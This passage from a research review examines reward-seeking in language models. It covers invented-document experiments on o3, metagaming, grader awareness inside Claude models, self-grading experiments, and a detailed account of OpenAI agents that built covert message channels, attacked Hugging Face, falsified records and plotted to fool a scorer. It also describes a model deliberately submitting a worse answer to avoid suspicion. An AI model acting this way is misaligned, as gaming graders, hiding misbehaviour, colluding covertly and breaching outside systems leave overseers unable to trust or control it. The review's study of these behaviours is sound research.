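Percentage points can understate a change when a model almost always or almost never does something, so the researchers also compared the logarithms of the odds. An increase from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by about 5, while an increase from 48% to 52%, also 4 points, multiplies them by only about 1.2.

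Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. With the compact style, for example, the version trained to please the grader showed a gap of 81 points in favour of the grader over users. On three other coding tests, the method still worked for the grader and leadership versions, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

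The researchers blame that version's training. They point out that the original model already favoured the grader and that the training had at least moved it towards users. This is plausible, but it makes the gap in a single model harder to interpret than a change in the gap between two versions.

They also repeated one experiment five times on a smaller model with reshuffled documents, and the rates stayed within 6 points of one another. Any two runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so the true variation could be larger.

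### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3 that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They compared every pair of the four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) on all three style choices, training 36 copies of each checkpoint to do so. They then measured the style of the code these copies wrote on 14 sets of tasks.

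On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whichever other authority the documents set against the grader. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so training seems to have made o3 more responsive to the grader in particular. The increase was clearest on short Python tasks and on a task involving a promise. It was smaller and less certain on longer programming exercises and on tasks that included a moral dilemma. The researchers don't know why, but the model may have recalled the invented documents less often on those tasks.

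Later checkpoints might also have learned the documents better, or reasoned for longer and so had more chances to recall them. Højmark and colleagues examined these and several other explanations and concluded that none adequately accounted for the increase.

Following a grader's preferred style of quotation marks is fairly innocent. A programmer might do the same with an automatic style checker, whatever the boss prefers. The promise task is more revealing. The model needs a file-editing tool to finish its work, but a supervisor will grant the required permission only if the model promises never to use the tool. The model can therefore finish only by breaking its promise.

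This time the documents for one copy described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, while the documents for the other copy swapped what the grader rewards and what the leaders want.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

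The change in belief multiplied the odds that the model would break its promise by about 68 for the late checkpoint and about 2 for the early one. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report to avoid a penalty.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any invented documents. The experiment therefore made a model that usually broke its promise keep it, by teaching it that the grader rewarded honesty. Teaching it that the leadership wanted honesty was much less effective. A company that saw only the 9% rate could easily have concluded that its model valued honesty.

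In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated broken commitments as failures, worked out that the tests would fail if it kept its word, and decided to break its promise anyway. It wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." The researchers chose this transcript because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way.

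### Models trained to cheat

In separate work, Redwood Research had trained two openly available models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks in which they learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their code. Højmark and colleagues compared each model with its original version, using the choice between compact lists and loops. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points to 86 for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi. OpenAI's leadership and grader are less relevant to Kimi, so its absolute numbers are harder to interpret. But Redwood's researchers already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b was learning to seek reward faster and more explicitly than Kimi.

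Training seems to have taught Redwood's models, particularly gpt-oss-120b, a general tendency to satisfy graders as well as specific ways to cheat on tests. Invented documents about graders changed how the models wrote lists, even though the documents never mentioned the cheats the models had learned, and a narrow habit of hacking tests wouldn't cause that change.

These results don't measure how strongly the public version of o3 seeks reward. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, and Redwood made its cheating models for research. The original gpt-oss-120b is public, and its 33 points suggest that it is somewhat sensitive to graders, but this was tested on only one style choice in short tasks.

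The increase during training also comes from one run of one model family. Højmark and colleagues didn't test every possible authority, so something they left out, such as OpenAI's published specification for how its models should behave, might influence the model more than the grader does. Training on invented documents could also have changed the models in other ways. The researchers had to adjust the recipe many times before it worked reliably, so if they found no gap in a new model, they couldn't tell whether it was indifferent to its grader or simply hadn't come to believe the documents. A more capable model might notice that someone had implanted the belief.

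### Why more training could have this effect

The toy model described earlier, in which varied tasks favour reasoning about reward, suggests one reason that the tendency might grow. On each task, the AI reasons about reward with probability p and otherwise relies on habits specific to that task. If s is its average reward when it reasons about reward and h its average reward when it uses its habits, its expected reward is

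p × s + (1 − p) × h

In the model, training can raise p, s and h. It raises the log-odds of p in proportion to p(1 − p)(s − h), and the log-odds of h in proportion to (1 − p) × h(1 − h).

Suppose p is 0.001, s is 0.7 and h is 0.5. The push on p is about 0.0002 and the push on h is about 0.25, more than a thousand times stronger. With only one task, the habits can catch up with reasoning about reward before that reasoning becomes common. Suppose instead that there are 10,000 tasks, and that reasoning about reward carries over perfectly from one to the next while habits don't carry over at all. The pushes on p add up to about 2, while the push on each habit is still only 0.25. Reasoning about reward can then spread before the habits improve enough to make it unnecessary.

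The result depends on those assumptions. Some habits, such as careful arithmetic, are useful across many tasks. An AI that reasons about its grader also still needs to know how to write the code, so the two skills may not be as separate as they are in the model. The o3 experiment fits the idea that more training can strengthen reward-seeking, but it doesn't test the claim about variety, because the researchers compared checkpoints from one run without varying the number of tasks. Researchers could test that claim by training small language models on different numbers of tasks and measuring how well each skill carries over.

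### Reasoning about graders

The written reasoning from the same o3 run also supports this conclusion. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) defines "metagaming" as reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the task's story. In a test about falsifying records, for example, a late checkpoint's reasoning included speculation about whether the scoring system checked for certain keywords.

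Metagaming increased during training, in tests of the model's honesty and in difficult engineering tasks. In the test about falsifying records, metagaming increased while the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The model also began using odd words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever it thought was overseeing it, which made the behaviour harder for researchers to find.

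According to OpenAI's alignment blog, successful reward hacking remained very rare in training over the same period. This suggests that thinking about the grader can increase a model's reward without leading it to cheat. For instance, a model that guesses at hidden tests may check unusual inputs that it would otherwise have ignored.

Metagaming is weaker evidence of reward-seeking than the experiments with invented documents, because a model can think about its grader and still do what the user wants. In one test, later o3 checkpoints considered a wider range of ideas about what would earn reward, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. Readers can also disagree about what a transcript shows. The critical essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether the published examples are metagaming.

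OpenAI later gave o3 safety training and released it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the released model with the late checkpoint:

| Test | Metagaming before and after | Misaligned actions before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Admitting that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |
| Scoring badly on purpose to avoid losing deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

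The first row might mean that safety training gave o3 better motives, or that it taught o3 to stop writing about graders. The researchers couldn't yet tell which. The other rows show that the training didn't remove metagaming everywhere. Doing safety training first doesn't appear to prevent it either. A commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* quotes a report that reasoning about reward also increased when researchers gave safety-trained models further capabilities training, though the researchers hadn't studied this in depth.

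Metagaming seems to be very rare in ordinary use, at least in what models write. OpenAI's reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of the company's internal conversations with its coding agent, Codex, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. The samples came from different models, so the rates aren't comparable.

### Signs of grader awareness inside Claude

A model can think about its grader without writing anything down. Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Opus 4.8, the *System Card* (2026), describes a search for such thoughts. The researchers first used an AI to review several hundred thousand training transcripts. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 wrote about how to satisfy a grader in a way that departed from what the task asked for. Sometimes it chose an answer by guessing what a hidden test would catch, or submitted an answer that its own reasoning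 had shown to be wrong.

The researchers then examined the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes each token. A second system translated these into short English descriptions for fifty random tokens in each of tens of thousands of training episodes. An AI classifier judged whether the descriptions were about grading.

In about 5% of the episodes, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.8 was thinking about a grader, although neither the instructions nor the model mentioned one. In 0.5% of all episodes, the model seemed to adapt its behaviour to game the grader. That figure includes episodes whose instructions discussed grading, and many of those cases may be harmless.

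Anthropic doesn't trust the method to give precise rates. The method could have missed thoughts at tokens the researchers didn't sample, and the classifier may have made mistakes. The episodes also come from throughout training, so the final model's rate could differ. The 5% figure measures awareness of graders, which is much broader than a desire for reward.

Anthropic called Opus 4.8's growing speculation about graders its most concerning observation from the model's training, but found that the model's outward behaviour had improved. For example, the model never reported flawed results uncritically in a test designed to catch this. But an AI that wanted high scores would also try to do well on such a test. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model that the company had asked to review a draft of the assessment, pointed out that no test specifically looked for a model gaming its training.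 Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, adds that the AI evaluators came largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

It is harder to show that such thoughts affect behaviour, because researchers have to alter the thoughts and see whether behaviour changes. In Opus 4.8, Anthropic suppressed activations linked to a related thought, that the model is being tested. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately overall, and deception and cooperation with misuse increased especially sharply. Suppressing unrelated activations had a weaker effect in the same direction, and all the interventions made the model's writing worse, so the thought of being tested probably explains only part of the increase.

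Anthropic reported a more direct result for Claude Fable 5. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary, the model's internal activity differed between training tasks that were easier and harder to hack. Both this difference and the model's unwritten reasoning about graders increased over training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This suggests that Fable 5 was using that representation to score well. Suppression can also lower a model's score by impairing its performance in general, so the size of the drop is meaningful only when compared with the effect of suppressing an unrelated representation.

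Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, reports no new concerning alignment properties and calls the model the company's most aligned so far on an automated behavioural audit. Its summary of findings doesn't discuss graders, and a better audit score can't show on its own that a model has stopped seeking high scores.

### What the model wants the reward for

The broken promises could have come from an AI whose goal is reward itself, or from one trying to avoid retraining and protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, because both will do what the grader rewards while they are being graded.

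The tests of released o3 are weak evidence that it cares about more than reward. In the test in the last row of the table above, researchers told the model that scoring above a certain level would stop the company from deploying it. It took the misaligned option in 10.8% of samples, apparently in part because of what would happen to its deployment or abilities. An AI that cared only about its score on the current task would have no reason to care about those consequences. The result doesn't rule out such an AI, since it might still score badly if it guessed that the grader wanted a low score, but an influence seeker would have a clearer reason to score badly.

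Other evidence suggests a short horizon. While deciding how to answer a safety board, the late o3 checkpoint wrote, "But we only care about grade for this conversation." An on-episode reward seeker might well think this, but it is one remark in a transcript that researchers selected, and the same model could reason quite differently elsewhere. OpenAI's reviewers also found that the model showed no awareness of being in deployment in any of the confirmed examples of metagaming in ordinary use. This fits Mallen's suggestion that a reward seeker might act as though it were still in training, though the model could equally be repeating a habit of thought.

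Højmark and colleagues suggest that researchers could use contrastive documents to study other dispositions. A natural choice would be how far ahead a model's goals extend. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that confessing to a hack earns reward now but leads developers to repair the tests for later episodes, and teach another copy that confessing earns the same reward but leads to no repair. If only the first copy lied about hacking, this would be evidence that the model's goals extend beyond the current episode.

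Testing whether these models would seize their reward channel would require a different experiment. In the promise task, the late checkpoint did what it thought the grader wanted, but it had no opportunity to take control of the grader. An AI that would be content with a high score from its developers would make the same choice in this task as one that would take over the scoring system if it could.

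## Evidence that language models interfere with how they are scored

Some models have had more opportunity than o3 to interfere with their own scoring. About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the most serious case, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and some falsified records they expected the scorer to read. But there is little evidence that any model has defended a score against people, and almost none about what a model does once it has a score it trusts.

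Four questions help to relate each case to the dispute about takeover:

- Did the model alter the reward channel, or only exploit the task?
- Did it seek anything beyond the current episode?
- Did it hide or defend what it had done?
- Did it stop once its score was secure?

An AI of the kind Cohen describes would alter its reward channel, defend it and keep making it more secure. A cheaply satisfied AI might also alter the channel, but would have no reason to do more once it had its score.

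The Hugging Face agents were taking an evaluation, which measures a model instead of training it, so they could gain a score but no reward in the strict sense. They may still have acted as if they were in training.

### Giving a model control of its reward

Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on increasingly serious kinds of gaming, then gave them access to the code that set their reward. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that when a model learned to reward hack in production training environments, it also began to engage in sabotage and other misbehaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite both papers when they warn that a reward seeker might eventually try to seize the reward process. They add that inoculation prompting prevents only part of the harm.

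Denison and colleagues' design can show whether training a model on milder cheating leads it to tamper with its reward, but not how often a model without that training would tamper. Even when misbehaviour spreads, this doesn't show that the model wants reward, because some misbehaviour, such as sabotage, may not raise its score.

A simpler experiment lets the model set its own reward. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small, openly available models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They compared three conditions:

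| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Self-grading | Yes | The model's own grade |

The honest and self-grading conditions used the same prompt, so any difference between them should come from the link between grade and reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while the external score stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. On the summarising task, the models' grades exceeded the external score by about 0.92 in the self-grading condition and 0.55 in the honest one. So the models were already generous to themselves, and the link to reward added about 0.37. (The external score measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. A good summary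 in different words would score badly, which may account for some of the gap in both conditions.)

Grade inflation was much smaller on tasks with clearly right or wrong answers. On film reviews, it was about 0.20 when grades were linked to reward and close to zero or negative when they weren't. A model could also inflate its grades and still do the task, as Mistral did when it got about 75% of its arithmetic right.

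Africa and Ting also prove that an agent able to set its own reward should do so however far ahead it cares. Let γ be the discount factor, and let r be the most that honest work can earn in one step, where full reward is 1. An agent that always gives itself full marks collects

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

If it spends the first step on honest work and gives itself full marks from then on, it collects at most

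r + γ/(1 − γ)

The difference is 1 − r for any γ. If r is 0.2, an agent that works honestly loses 0.8, whether it cares only about the next step or plans forever. This agrees with the earlier finding that a short horizon discourages tampering much less than it discourages defence. The proof assumes that full marks are always available, so the agent never has anything to defend.

The experiment shows how quickly training produces tampering when the reward channel is open. It doesn't show that either model wanted reward, because the update would make high grades more likely even in a model that didn't know what the grades were for. Africa and Ting think that separating the grade from the reward removes the immediate incentive to tamper for models of this size. They warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades anyway, for instance to influence whether developers deploy it.

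### Stealing answers without touching the score

Most of the cheating that developers find earns the model a good score without interfering with the scorer. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says that the vast majority of cheating in the training runs behind the incident involved finding answers, usually on public websites or in a project's version history.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, saw similar behaviour when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR says a model cheats when it does better by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, but gave no percentage. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted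 hidden code that gave the expected answer.

The cheating made it hard to say how capable the model was. METR was estimating the model's time horizon. This is the length of the tasks it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR trusts none of these figures. Excluding the cheating attempts also left no data for several of the long tasks, which suggests that the model cheated most where honest success was hardest.

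METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate is not a fixed trait of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also was not trying to determine the model's motives. A reward seeker would steal answers, but so would a model that habitually tries every available route to a solution.

There is better evidence that the model hid things. From its own tests and from incidents that OpenAI shared with it, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour. The incidents included attempts to instruct another instance to hide the evidence. METR took some comfort from this, because OpenAI had caught the behaviour and reported it. It said it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, which might have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says that their review did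 not change its conclusions.)

In its system card for Claude Mythos, Anthropic described a more calculated case of hiding. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

An AI that cared only about the current episode could also give up some of its score to avoid discovery, as this model did, if a check might come before its score was final. Suppose a perfect answer scores 1 but has a 20% chance of prompting a check that cuts the score to 0, while a slightly worse answer scores 0.9 and has a 2% chance of prompting one. The perfect answer is worth 0.80 on average and the worse one about 0.88. The model's choice would be evidence of long-term planning only if nobody could have checked until after the episode. This is also a single case, so it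 doesn't show how often the model behaves this way.

### What the Hugging Face agents were after

The test that led to the Hugging Face attack, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Under the instructions, an agent fails if it uses any other route. But some of the weaknesses can't be used to get the flag. According to OpenAI, 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model. These make up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

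METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of what the agents did. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

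OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents found a way to leave notes for one another in a shared software store. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the specified weakness. They thought this wouldn't be enough, because a paper about ExploitGym had led them to expect a second check, in which a model would read each transcript and fail any agent that had got its flag any other way than through that weakness.

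OpenAI had not set up that check. METR believes that any of the agents could have got a perfect score just by handing in its flag. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool a scorer that did not work as they imagined, and attacked Hugging Face in the hope of learning more about the scorer.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. METR reported in August that learning how the scorer worked seems to have mattered more, partly because many agents were already sure that their tasks had no solution. METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

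OpenAI's report, published at about the same time, still says that the agents were trying to find the solutions online. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since a record of somebody else's attempt could contain both an answer and a clue about how the test is scored. METR's figures are rough because METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and didn't have time to check its classifications in detail. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that the model was sometimes misleading on purpose.

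An agent that steals an answer is exploiting the task, while one that studies the scorer to deceive it is preparing to tamper with the reward channel.

### How far the tampering went

The agents tried three general approaches: replacing the programs they had to break into with easier ones, falsifying the records of what they had done, and interfering with the scoring process itself. By 13 July, when METR's investigation period ended, the agents hadn't found a general way to get past the scorer.

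The agents did falsify some records. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had made a command appear to return output that it hadn't returned. All of these were small, obvious tests. Many agents also aimed to erase evidence that they had seen a flag they weren't supposed to have, but METR found no case where one succeeded. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but METR found false outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. The two reports may be describing different logs.

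The agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, but seldom people. METR found that agents often reasoned about how to get past automatic security checks, usually when a check was blocking their next step, but it found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to avoid human detection. In the clearest examples, agents gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious changes they submitted to Hugging Face.

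The agents also made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, even though a scorer that could read a whole transcript might have read that too. METR doesn't know why. One possibility it suggests is that the agents learned that scorers ignore this reasoning, because OpenAI avoids training on it. If so, they hid only what they expected to affect their score. A schemer would have had more reason to hide its plans from people.

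There is less evidence about defence. In June, before the attack, an agent used administrator access to create a lasting account in OpenAI's software store, and agents kept control of the store until OpenAI took it offline in July. They were preserving useful access, but OpenAI doesn't say that they were protecting a score. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, the agents METR quotes didn't resist. One decided to wait until the service recovered, and another told other agents that a credential no longer worked. But most of the agents had already stopped running by then, and METR did not examine the attacks on OpenAI's systems that continued until 19 July.

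### Whether they would have stopped

The agents kept working for days after they had a flag that would have passed, but they did not believe that their score was secure. If an agent thought there was an 80% chance that the scorer would read its transcript and fail it, it expected a score of only 0.2 from a flag that would actually have scored 1. Their persistence therefore does not clearly support Cohen's view that a reward maximizer will always seek a little more security. Whether a reward satisfies an AI similarly depends on whether the AI trusts that it will receive it.

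One agent came close to having a score it trusted. It had planned to tamper with its own scoring, partly to gather information for the others. Shortly before submitting, it decided that the flag it already had was more than 90% likely to be right. It estimated that tampering would help in less than 5% of cases and that the risk of failing the task by tampering was perhaps 20% or more. It removed its preparations and kept to the simpler plan.

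This is roughly how the earlier rule for cooperation predicts that a reward seeker will behave when the safe option is good enough. But the agent stopped because tampering was risky, not because it had no use for a more certain score. If tampering had been safe, it might well have gone ahead. (It was also still cheating, since it planned to submit a flag it had obtained by a forbidden route.)

We can't infer from the incident what the rest would have done with a secure score. Submitting an answer normally ended an agent's run, so it had no chance to guard the result afterward. A large fraction of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, also stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR thinks some outside process probably shut them down.

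### What training had rewarded

OpenAI searched earlier training runs for the origins of this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way to access the stored original and copied it. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no control for this. The agent discovered that it had far more power over the computer than anyone intended, and used it to change the time. Both agents received reward, so training reinforced whatever had led them to do this.

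Neither agent altered its grader, and the second arguably did what the task asked, though in a way nobody had foreseen. But an agent rewarded for many such successes may learn to search its environment for workarounds whenever the normal method fails. OpenAI found that this kind of probing, and cheating in general, increased during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

A habit of this sort, without any desire for reward, could have produced much of the Hugging Face incident. An impossible task would trigger the habit, and more time would give the agents more chances to act on it. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had larger reasoning budgets. The agents' detailed attention to an imagined scorer is harder to explain as a habit. They worked out what the scorer would look at, which evidence it would reject and which records it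 would probably trust, then planned around those beliefs. This is reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues define it, whatever the agents ultimately wanted.

The behaviour also depended heavily on the setting. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents compromised outside systems over a hundred times less often when they ran with the software and instructions used in the company's products. This is evidence against a fixed drive to seize the scorer at every opportunity, but a reward seeker might also behave this way if it took those instructions as a sign that somebody would penalise the attack.

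### Whether so much cooperation counts against selfishness

These agents shared discoveries freely, passed on their notes when their own time was running out, and took orders from coordinators. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. METR noticed no free-riding and very few explicit trades. By contrast, if each instance cares only about its own score, copies should have trouble conspiring and good reason to report one another.

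Most of this help is consistent with selfishness. An agent with an impossible task had almost nothing to lose, and a general way to fool the scorer would have benefited it as much as any other agent, so helping to look for one was a sensible way to pursue its own score. It could have left the search to the others, but it had little else to do.

The agents that risked their own runs are a better test. Some disabled the program they were supposed to break into, to see whether an easier one would replace it. If the experiment failed, they could no longer pass. Others arranged for information about the scorer to reach the group after their own runs had ended. One of them noted that it would never see the result and called the act altruistic. An on-episode reward seeker has no reason to send information that will arrive only after its own run ends.

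How much this proves depends on what the volunteers gave up. Suppose an experiment would raise the chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points for each of 500 other agents, or half an expected pass in total. An agent that gave up a 1% chance of passing to volunteer would need to care about another agent's score only 2% as much as its own. An agent that gave up a 20% chance would need to care 40% as much.

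Many volunteers were in the first position, or thought they were. But the agent that called its sacrifice "rational" had a very large budget left, worried about wasting it, and agreed only after other agents pressed it. METR couldn't determine how the agent's experiment turned out. Another agent promised to volunteer, tried to put it off for two hours, and then seems to have given in when a peer told it to honour its commitment. This reluctance suggests that the agents cared about their own scores, along with something else.

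The agents may have cooperated because cooperation had so often worked, rather than out of concern for one another. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official messaging tool. It found that some had learned to use improvised channels even when the tool was switched off, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. During one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were meant to keep separate, rose sharply. OpenAI wiped the software store on 6 July, which erased an earlier message board, but within two days the agents had found new ways to leave messages.

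Obedience is another possible explanation. One coordinator sent roughly 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active, and METR thinks agents may have treated messages like these as instructions. One agent considering a sacrifice reasoned, "We should obey collective." A model trained to follow instructions might do this for any authority that seemed legitimate, without caring how the other agents scored.

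METR's selection of transcripts also makes cooperation look more common than it was. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR found its main set of transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board. The 90% figure describes agents that had already spent hours in a group devoted to cheating. Most of the other agents may never have found the board, so they didn't necessarily refuse to cooperate.

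None of the agents told people what was happening. METR found between three and six that considered it, some of which saw no way to do it. This is worrying for anyone who hopes that copies will report one another, but it doesn't test Mallen's argument about selfish monitors. These agents had no reward for reporting, no obvious person to tell, and good reason to think that exposure would end their chance of passing.

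The cooperation is therefore evidence against the strict claim that each instance cares only about its own score, at least for OpenAI's research model in this setting. It doesn't show that the agents shared a long-term goal. Slight concern for peers, a habit from training and a willingness to follow orders could together explain it, and any of these could also undermine a plan that relies on copies being selfish. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by repeating a harmless version of the test while increasing what agents lose by making sacrifices, removing the coordinators, or rewarding agents for reporting what they saw.

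### The cases compared

In the table, "not tested" means the setting gave the model no real chance to show the behaviour or nobody looked for it. The label appears most often in the last column, which matters a great deal to the dispute. To test that column's behaviour directly, researchers would give a model full marks that it had good reason to trust, leave it able to tamper with a contained copy of the scoring system, and check whether it did anything more.

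| Case | Did it alter the reward channel? | Did it seek anything beyond the episode? | Did it hide or defend what it did? | Did it stop once its score was secure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that grade themselves | Yes, by inflating the grade that set their reward | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's tests | METR describes only exploiting the tests | Not tested | It hid misbehaviour in some incidents; defence not tested | Not tested |
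| Claude Mythos | No known alteration; it obtained the correct answers | Unclear | It hid the cheating by worsening its answer; defence not tested | It chose less than a perfect score, to avoid suspicion |
| Hugging Face agents | They tried to, and falsified some records | Some helped other agents at the expense of their own runs | They hid things from the scorer but seldom from people; little sign of defence | Not tested for most; one gave up tampering as too risky |
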